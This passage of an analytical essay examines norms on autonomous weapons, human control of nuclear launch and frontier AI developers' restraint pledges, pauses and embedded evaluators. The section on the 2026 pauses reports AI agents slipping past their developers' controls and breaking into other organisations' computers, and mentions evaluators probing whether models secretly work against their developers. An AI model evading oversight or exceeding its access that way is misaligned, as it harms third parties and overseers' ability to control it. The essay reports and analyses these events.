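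Having a rival outside the treaty did not by itself make members leave. Finland and Poland joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2012 even though Russia had been outside it from the beginning. Russia's absence became a serious problem only when its neighbours thought it might attack them. That fear sharply raised the gain from having mines in the earlier inequality, while the sanction for leaving legally was little more than criticism.

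Norway's decision to stay shows that a changed threat wasn't enough to make a state leave either. Norway has a much shorter border with Russia than Finland does, so it may need mines less. It also hosted the 1997 negotiations that produced the treaty's text, and its officials may identify with the ban more strongly. Only a country with Finland's border and Norway's history would let us separate the two explanations, and there isn't one.

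It is also uncertain how much the first states to leave influenced the others. The joint announcement spared each Baltic government from facing criticism alone, and Finland followed within two weeks. But Finnish officials had been discussing withdrawal since 2024, and five neighbours with the same enemy might well have left at about the same time without influencing each other. The evidence for a cascade would be stronger if a state that faced no greater threat than before withdrew and cited the five as a precedent.

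## Norms on military AI since 2012

The treaties on mines and nuclear warheads limit objects that an inspector can count. A norm of human control over weapons instead limits who or what may choose a target, which outsiders can rarely see. If a drone hits a truck, the wreckage may show what kind of drone it was, but not whether a person or software chose the target.

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. Many weapons can work either this way or under closer control. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (Bode and Huelss, 2022) gives the example of Aegis, an American air defence system with four modes. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator controls decisions about lethal force. Another mode, meant for when the operators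 are incapacitated, lets the system fire in self-defence. An Aegis ship carries the same missiles in both modes, so inspecting it would not reveal which mode the crew had used.

Records of human approval may also fail to show whether a person properly considered each target. An operator who approves 120 targets an hour has 30 seconds for each on average, but the log will still show 120 human decisions.

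In March 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in 2020, and that the drones could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish whether any of them had chosen its own target, and outsiders still don't know. Such breaches may never be discovered, and in the repeated game described earlier, cheating cannot be deterred once more than half of breaches stay hidden, however patient the players are. A norm of human control therefore has to rely mostly on what armed forces themselves think of it.

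### Talks that any state can block

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Two days later the Pentagon issued a directive requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive bans none of them outright and doesn't require a person to approve each strike. The Pentagon kept the human judgment standard when it updated the directive in 2023.

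The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began work in 2013, modeled itself on the land-mine campaign. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, by Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace group that belongs to the newer campaign, explains that the model fits poorly because autonomy is now built into sensors, drones and command networks, and few states are prepared to prohibit what they increasingly see as the future of warfare.

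Governments discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose five protocols cover weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they agreed in 2013 to hold expert meetings and held them in each of the next three years. A standing group of government experts followed. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, so any one party can block a decision. If each party independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, all 128 would accept it only 28 per cent of the time.

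Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that governments at the December 2021 review conference could not agree to begin negotiations. Russia, India and the United States were among those that doubted the need for a new treaty, according to diplomatic sources in Cyprus Mail (2021).

The UN General Assembly needs only a majority to adopt a resolution, but its resolutions aren't binding. In November 2023 its disarmament committee voted 164 to 5 for a resolution on autonomous weapons. The United States voted for it, Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. Two years later the United States voted against a similar resolution. According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), 163 states voted for the latest resolution on 29 October 2026. That was one fewer than in 2023.

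Governments have also tried non-binding agreements. At a summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. The United States presented its own political declaration there, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. BTW Media reports that at the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of 85 states signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

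The A Coruña declaration was not binding. According to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026), its 20 points included human oversight, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a prisoner's dilemma. That description fits autonomous weapons better than the declaration, because an army gains little by skipping its own risk assessments. The refusals therefore suggest that the big powers objected to limits in principle, or to agreeing on them with each other, more than to the particular measures.

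### The review conference of November 2026

At an expert session in March 2026, the number of states that wanted to move to treaty negotiations rose from over 40 to over 70 in a week, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF. On 4 September the experts adopted a final report by consensus, as their chair later told a United Nations committee. The report included elements of a possible agreement but left open whether it would be binding.

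Russia and the United States had insisted on cuts to the report. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the deletions included all references to design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Investigators would need traceability to reconstruct who or what had chosen a target, so the cuts removed the part of the text most likely to shorten the detection lag.

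In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The conference met in Geneva from 16 November. By the middle of the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

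The majority then gave way step by step. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the last night. (He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.)

| When | What the draft told governments to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
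| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Governments accepted the last version without a vote. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

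Russia did the most to weaken the mandate. It refused the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept it. The United States also worked to soften the text. ThePrint reported in March that both governments had argued that existing law was enough. Washington wanted any negotiations to last five years, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

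China's position is harder to classify. Bode and Huelss count it among 30 states that had backed a ban by January 2021, though China supported banning only use. But in 2018 China defined the weapons so narrowly that they would have to be impossible to switch off and indiscriminate in their effects. No competent army would want such a weapon, so this ban would be shallow in the sense that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom describe. In the expert talks, China joined Israel, Russia and the United States in insisting that the rules cover only "lethal" systems, according to the research institute SIPRI. India has been more openly sceptical, expressing doubts in 2021 and voting against the 2023 resolution.

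About half the world's states now support a binding agreement, well above the one-third at which Finnemore and Sikkink think a norm may reach a tipping point, but most of the states that produce the most advanced weapons do not. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as was done for land mines, where no single state could block it. At first, though, the treaty would mainly bind countries with little to give up.

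### Norms that form through use

Brazil's ambassador complained in Geneva that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Bode and Huelss argue that armed forces are meanwhile making norms of their own. They separate fundamental norms, which concern what is right, from procedural norms, which concern what works well in an organisation. An army that develops, tests and trains with an automated weapon settles into a way of operating it. If that way seems efficient, rivals feel pressure to follow, and a merely practical arrangement can come to look legitimate. Bode and Huelss call this "silent norm-making" because it happens without public debate.

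Their main evidence comes from air defence. For decades crews have relied on systems such as Patriot to track and engage missiles and aircraft faster than people can. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one over Iraq, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the batteries ran largely automatically and that the army had trained their operators to trust the software. The operators were formally in control but had little time or independent information to check the software.

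The 2012 directive gives the argument some further support. It did not require senior review for supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. Armed forces had used such systems for years, so officials were writing an existing practice into the new rule. Long use had made automation acceptable for this purpose, but the exemption did not cover weapons that select people as targets.

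The drone war in Ukraine is a newer test. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so both sides have fitted drones with software that keeps following a target the pilot has chosen. At first the pilot might hand over control only in the last few seconds. Later versions could take over from further away, or search an area for anything that looks like a tank. Each step is small and has a good military reason, a pattern Bode and Huelss would expect.

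Evidence on how widely autonomous weapons are already used is thin and contradictory. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes the battlefield robots in Ukraine as firmly under human control. Activists quoted by the Los Angeles Times say drones able to strike independently are already in use in some conflicts. Both could be right about different weapons, and Anews notes that public information often doesn't show how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

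One objection to Bode and Huelss is that their argument can become circular, because if whatever armies do counts as a norm, nothing could prove the theory wrong. To show that practice has changed what people think is right, one would need to find governments defending a degree of automation they used to condemn. Despite decades of automated air defence, 163 states have voted for new rules. On the other hand, the draft discussed in Geneva in March called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", which is loose enough to cover almost anything armies already do.

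Air defence may also be a special case, because its targets are mostly missiles and aircraft and a crew that hesitates may die. The drift also doesn't go only one way. After the Patriot accidents, the advisory board recommended giving operators more control. But the feedback was unusually good, because the victims were allied airmen whose governments investigated. An automated strike that kills civilians behind enemy lines may receive less scrutiny.

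Sherman (2022), in *Fighting in the Future Tense*, attributes the United States' development of these weapons, despite growing opposition abroad, to a conflict between the norms of international institutions and those of the defence world, where officials feel a duty to innovate. On this account, many officers accept autonomous weapons before anyone has used them, whereas Bode and Huelss put more weight on habits formed during development and use. The two processes could reinforce each other. Air defence is convincing evidence that human control can become nominal, but much weaker evidence that the wider public norm has changed.

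If practice does shape norms, diplomats have reason to hurry and to watch what armies do. In February 2026, the political scientist Michael Horowitz warned that UN negotiations could lose touch with events on the ground, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. His surveys found that Americans were more willing to develop autonomous weapons when rivals did.

### Human control over nuclear launch

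The strongest candidate for a norm shared by rivals is that people, not machines, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed this when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia joined neither statement and had made no comparable public pledge.

Most leaders can easily follow the norm against letting software launch a nuclear attack. A president who broke it would be giving up the most important decision in the job, so restraint could be self-interest. Automation becomes more tempting when a government fears that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if that happened. Former Soviet officers have said that its designers considered a fully automatic version, but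 that the system they built still needed duty officers in a bunker to act. This is unusually good evidence of restraint, because someone seems to have proposed full automation when there was a military case for it. It doesn't show whether the objection was moral or a fear of accidents.

Requiring a human decision may also provide less protection than it seems to. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Suppose a system gives a false alarm once in ten years and a real attack comes once in a thousand years. About 99 alarms in 100 will then be false, whatever confidence level the display shows. An officer who has learned to trust the software may approve its recommendation without doubting it as Petrov did, and the government could still truthfully say that a human had decided.

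Attempts to write the norm into wider agreements have had little success. The first version of the American political declaration, in February 2023, included a pledge of human control over nuclear use, but the final version that November left it out. In late 2025 a large majority in the General Assembly's disarmament committee backed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia opposed it. They may have objected to discussing those systems at the United Nations rather than to human control itself. At a UN meeting on military AI in Geneva in 2026, many participants said humans must make decisions about nuclear use, but the meeting reached no consensus on measures, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

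Verification would be extremely difficult because inspectors would have to study the software and procedures of a nuclear command system, and what they learned could help an enemy disable it. This is the most extreme form of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. A government that allowed the inspection could still change the software the next day. The first public sign of a breach might be an unintended launch, by which time no response would matter.

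### A supplier's limits and a state's demand

In 2026 Anthropic's limits on military use of its AI led to a conflict with the US government. The company had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use". American policy doesn't prohibit fully autonomous weapons, so "all lawful use" could include them.

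On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally declared that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk. The department ordered Claude removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for it. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results under different laws.

| Court and date | Ruling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
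| Federal district court in California, 27 August | For Anthropic | The law concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and openly enforcing contract terms is neither |
| Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September | For the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 | By training restrictions into Claude, Anthropic had "manipulated" how it works, whatever its motive |

The judges also disagreed about the government's motives. The California judge, Rita Lin, found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The appeals court rejected the retaliation claim and held that the exclusion resulted from the contract dispute. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not treat honest and open restrictions as a supply chain risk. Anthropic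 said it was considering further review.

The Pentagon's practical argument was that commanders could not be sure Claude would do a lawful task when they needed it. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece, says the court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages. There is also a democratic argument that a company deciding which lawful operations can go ahead has a power over national defence that voters did not give it.

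Restrictions in software can block a forbidden use immediately, even on a secret network that no inspector could enter. This is an unusual advantage for a norm with slow feedback. The Pentagon saw this ability to block uses as a danger, and it punished a supplier for enforcing a norm. In Axelrod's metanorm game, by contrast, players punish those who fail to enforce one.

A supplier's refusal also restrains a state only if other suppliers refuse too. If five companies could do the work and each independently had an even chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse is about 3 per cent. Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, but that objection may not apply to better models.

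### How far each norm has spread

| Norm | Stage in the life cycle | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Humans should control autonomous weapons | A cascade among states that mostly lack the most advanced systems | Outsiders can't tell who or what chose a target |
| Armed forces should follow common principles for AI | Emergence, with fewer signatories in 2026 than in 2023 | The United States and China no longer sign |
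| Humans should decide on nuclear launch | Emergence between governments, and possibly internalisation within some of them | Nobody can check the software |
| Suppliers should refuse certain military uses | Emergence | The customer can punish the supplier and buy elsewhere |
| Less human control is acceptable if it works | Close to internalisation in air defence, and perhaps emerging in drone warfare | A visible accident can reverse it |

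The stages apply somewhat differently to each norm. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so the norm on nuclear launch could succeed without a worldwide cascade. A norm on autonomous weapons would have to cover many more actors, because small drones and the software to guide them are cheap. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly get hold of weapons that target people autonomously. Agreement among the major powers could slow the spread of such weapons, but those groups would not take part in the negotiations and would have little reputation to protect.

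## Pledges of restraint among frontier AI developers

The companies that build the most advanced AI models have made various promises to hold back when they can't make a model safe. The Pentagon noticed at once when Anthropic refused to let it use Claude in certain ways, but outsiders have much more trouble telling whether a company is keeping a promise about how fast it develops its own models.

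### The race as developers see it

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast would be reckless. He wants a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals copy its safety work.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. A norm could plausibly spread this way among companies that compete for the same researchers, but only if candidates can see the practice. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being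 ahead speeds up the whole field.

Developers get little feedback on whether their rivals are holding back. A company can keep a new AI system internal for months, and Fudenberg and Koh include this lag in their model of pacing.

There may be little warning of the danger either. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way. Three-quarters of the accumulated hazard falls in the last three months. A developer would therefore have about a 71 per cent chance of getting through the first 15 months unharmed, and might conclude that its critics had been wrong. It would then face about a 65 per cent chance of catastrophe in the remaining three months. Gan offers these numbers as an illustration, not an estimate.

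### A promise to pause, and its revision

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes it as a set of safeguards that Anthropic must add as its models reach certain levels of capability and risk. Under the first version, if the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training more powerful models until they were.

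Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that promise. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The new policy relied more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

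At most one company can have a significant lead over all its competitors. If every developer adopted the same rule, which applies only to a company with such a lead, the rule would bind at most one of them, and none in a close race.

Anthropic changed its promise openly, much as Finland and its neighbours left the Mine Ban Treaty, although no treaty required Anthropic to give six months' notice. The company had never publicly invoked the promise, so nobody knows whether it would have kept its word when doing so was expensive. Support weakened for the belief that such a promise should bind a company whose rivals have not made one.

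Other developers had allowed themselves similar flexibility from early on. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework let the company relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than its rival's. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework said the company's adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Even Anthropic's 2023 policy had an exception, but only for an extreme emergency in which a reckless actor was close to causing a global catastrophe.

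OpenAI's condition was the easiest for outsiders to check, because a release is public. Whether measures are "similar" is a matter of judgement, and the size of a company's lead depends partly on models its rivals haven't shown to anyone.

These clauses resemble the reciprocity that sustains cooperation in a repeated game, but they mainly harm bystanders. If a developer relaxes its safeguards because a rival did, the rival loses some of its competitive advantage, while everyone else faces two dangerous systems instead of one.

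### The pauses of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had slipped past their controls during testing or training, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computers. Both companies then paused some of their work. The details below come from their own announcements. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward.)

| Announced | Company | What it paused | For how long |
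|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, and external hacking evaluations | Several weeks |
| Late September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with access to tools | Until it was confident of additional safeguards |

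Anthropic paused part of its training six months after withdrawing its promise to pause. Neither company seems to have needed a binding promise to make it stop briefly when something had visibly gone wrong.

The pauses show that developers can respond within weeks to failures that outsiders can see. They are much weaker evidence of what a developer would do if only its own staff had seen a warning sign. The companies also had reasons other than a norm to stop, since they needed to repair faulty controls and could expect questions from regulators. Nor is two weeks a great sacrifice, since in Gan's scenario it would use up a twelfth of the leader's six-month head start.

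A pause at a company that had no such failure would be better evidence of a norm. Amodei called for something close to this when he urged every frontier developer to act as if the most serious incident, which happened at OpenAI, had been its own.

### From a letter to a plan

In July 2026, computer scientists published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development, and more than 1,300 had signed it by late September, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

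Amodei took up the phrase in September. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. By 2026 he thought that the models were worth studying, that AI was speeding up its own development, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's scenario, which gives some idea of what he might mean, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds, although that figure comes from the scenario's assumptions.

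Amodei proposed that each frontier developer give outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators that access whatever its rivals did.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that pacing was needed and promised evaluators with the same access. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan.

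Musk's version could make restraint harder to sustain. If companies keep developing models but release them later, each has more time to build a hidden lead before rivals can react. Later release would give the public some protection from misuse, but the summer's failures happened before release.

The word "pacing" is also vague. Amodei says it means taking enough time to make models safe and letting evaluators confirm that they are safe, not halting training or technical progress. Without an agreed speed, a company could advance as fast as it liked and still say it was pacing, and its rivals couldn't point to a breach.

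Amodei's November essay moves closer to a rule by proposing a law with five elements, including speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. But he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He had already acknowledged that some agreements between companies would raise legal problems and require government help, presumably because competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law. The Trump administration had repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

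### Evaluators inside the companies

By December 2026, companies had done more to carry out the promise of embedded evaluators than any other part of the plan. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm that it would pay directly and already ran a joint business group with. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

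In October, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says they received company laptops, office space and internal tools. METR can publish its findings without permission. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

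OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research, one of the three, is placing six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI can't demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

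In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI provides the access that each assessment needs, including selected models and training data, rather than the general access an employee has. The arrangement could still grow into what Altman promised. OpenAI later released data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so the data may help outsiders judge how fast the company is moving.

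Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can read only a small part of what a large AI company produces. He adds that large banks, which Anthropic uses as its comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners.

A small team of evaluators can detect repeated breaches much more easily than isolated ones, provided that the company doesn't choose which training runs the team sees. If the team examines a random 5 per cent of runs, it has a 5 per cent chance of finding a single bad run, but a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one of 50 runs that share a bad practice.

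Even with full access, evaluators may misjudge a model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that test results are hard to apply outside the test settings. Evaluators may be able to confirm that a company ran all the tests it promised, but not that the model is safe.

### The White House accord

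On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as one page long. The companies agreed to monitor their models and to have an internal team check the monitoring. An outside auditor would then assess both, and a committee of independent directors would review the audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement.

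The accord became easier to check on 3 December, when officials and the companies set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the board review by then too. Outsiders will quickly learn if a company fails to name an auditor, but they may take much longer to learn that an auditor examined too little.

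### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House announced both in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical commitments from the Chinese side, which kept the word "AI". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments also planned to share their methods of testing models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.

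Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". He gave no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

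Bessent added that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in the written statements after the talks.

An incident channel can keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It doesn't slow either country's research, and it carries news of a failure only if the government concerned knows about the failure and chooses to report it. The contest also continued, with Washington tightening its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the summit. Bessent said afterwards that American developers needed to keep their lead, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports.

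### What would make a company keep its word

| Commitment | Position in early December 2026 | Detection lag | Sanction | Internal cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause | Withdrawn | Long, since Anthropic judged its own safeguards | Criticism | Probably high among staff who joined because of its safety record |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Working inside the company | Shorter for habits than for single breaches | An unfavourable public report | Higher if staff talk freely to METR |
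| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Pilot agreements signed | Until the evaluators report | An unfavourable report, with some redactions | Uncertain after a dispute over staff contacts |
| White House accord | First deadlines at the end of the month | Short for a missed date, long for a weak audit | No formal penalty | Probably low for a new promise made under political pressure |
| American and Chinese dialogue | Leaders have met, guardrails undefined | Indefinite for secret research | Worse relations | Unknown |

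The internal costs in the table are guesses based on what employees have done. Amodei wrote his September essay after researchers had left Anthropic and publicly warned about existential threats from AI, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). He attributes his change of mind to faster progress and the incident at OpenAI, but the researchers' departure may well have influenced him too.

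In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two wrote on X, in a post quoted by CNBC, that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, then whoever is right about the dismissals, the dispute may have made it less risky for the company to break a pledge and harder for evaluators to find out.

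The law may provide part of the missing sanction. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several AI companies. A company that publicly promises an audit but doesn't carry it out might be accused of deception. But this would punish only false promises, so a company could avoid the risk by promising less.

### Whether holding back makes sense

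Critics of restraint argue that it lets someone less careful take the lead. Gan's simulations give this some support. In them, certain domestic rules that slow the leading country lower its own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one, because the rules take effect late in the race, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. The scenario assumes that the follower learns only half as much from safety research, so the result depends partly on which country is behind.

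Amodei proposes combining pacing with strict controls on chip exports, so that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. This makes restraint safer for American companies but makes an international agreement less attractive to China, which would have to accept second place while the agreement lasted.

Others suspect that safety rules would protect the companies already ahead. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has warned against letting corporations use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat". The suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown could preserve the leaders' positions and Anthropic has filed a draft application for a possible stock market listing. It applies more strongly to limits on who may develop AI than to outside evaluations, whose findings can embarrass the company that allows them.

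A different reply questions whether there is a race worth winning. On her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, Katja Grace accepts that many people are building AI as fast as they can, but denies that this shows speed is in their interest. Chess champions, she argues, might play fiercely at an event that gave prizes only for checkers. She also compares developers to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

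Grace is right that conduct alone doesn't reveal the payoffs. Developers may be mistaken about them, or may value being first for its own sake. But even if everyone would be better off if all developers held back, a single developer might do better by racing when its rivals won't stop. Roussel and colleagues calculated that a catastrophe had to be more than five times as bad to make a state pause when its rival was racing as when its rival was pausing. Grace's argument is therefore more persuasive against people who use the race as a reason not to seek an agreement than against a company that would stop if its rivals did.

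Restraint also depends on whether the first developer to arrive wins outright. One reader of Grace's post suggests that people confuse an arms race with that kind of contest. If second place is still worth a good deal, a developer that slows down risks only some of its income and influence, so it needs less assurance about its rivals to justify waiting.
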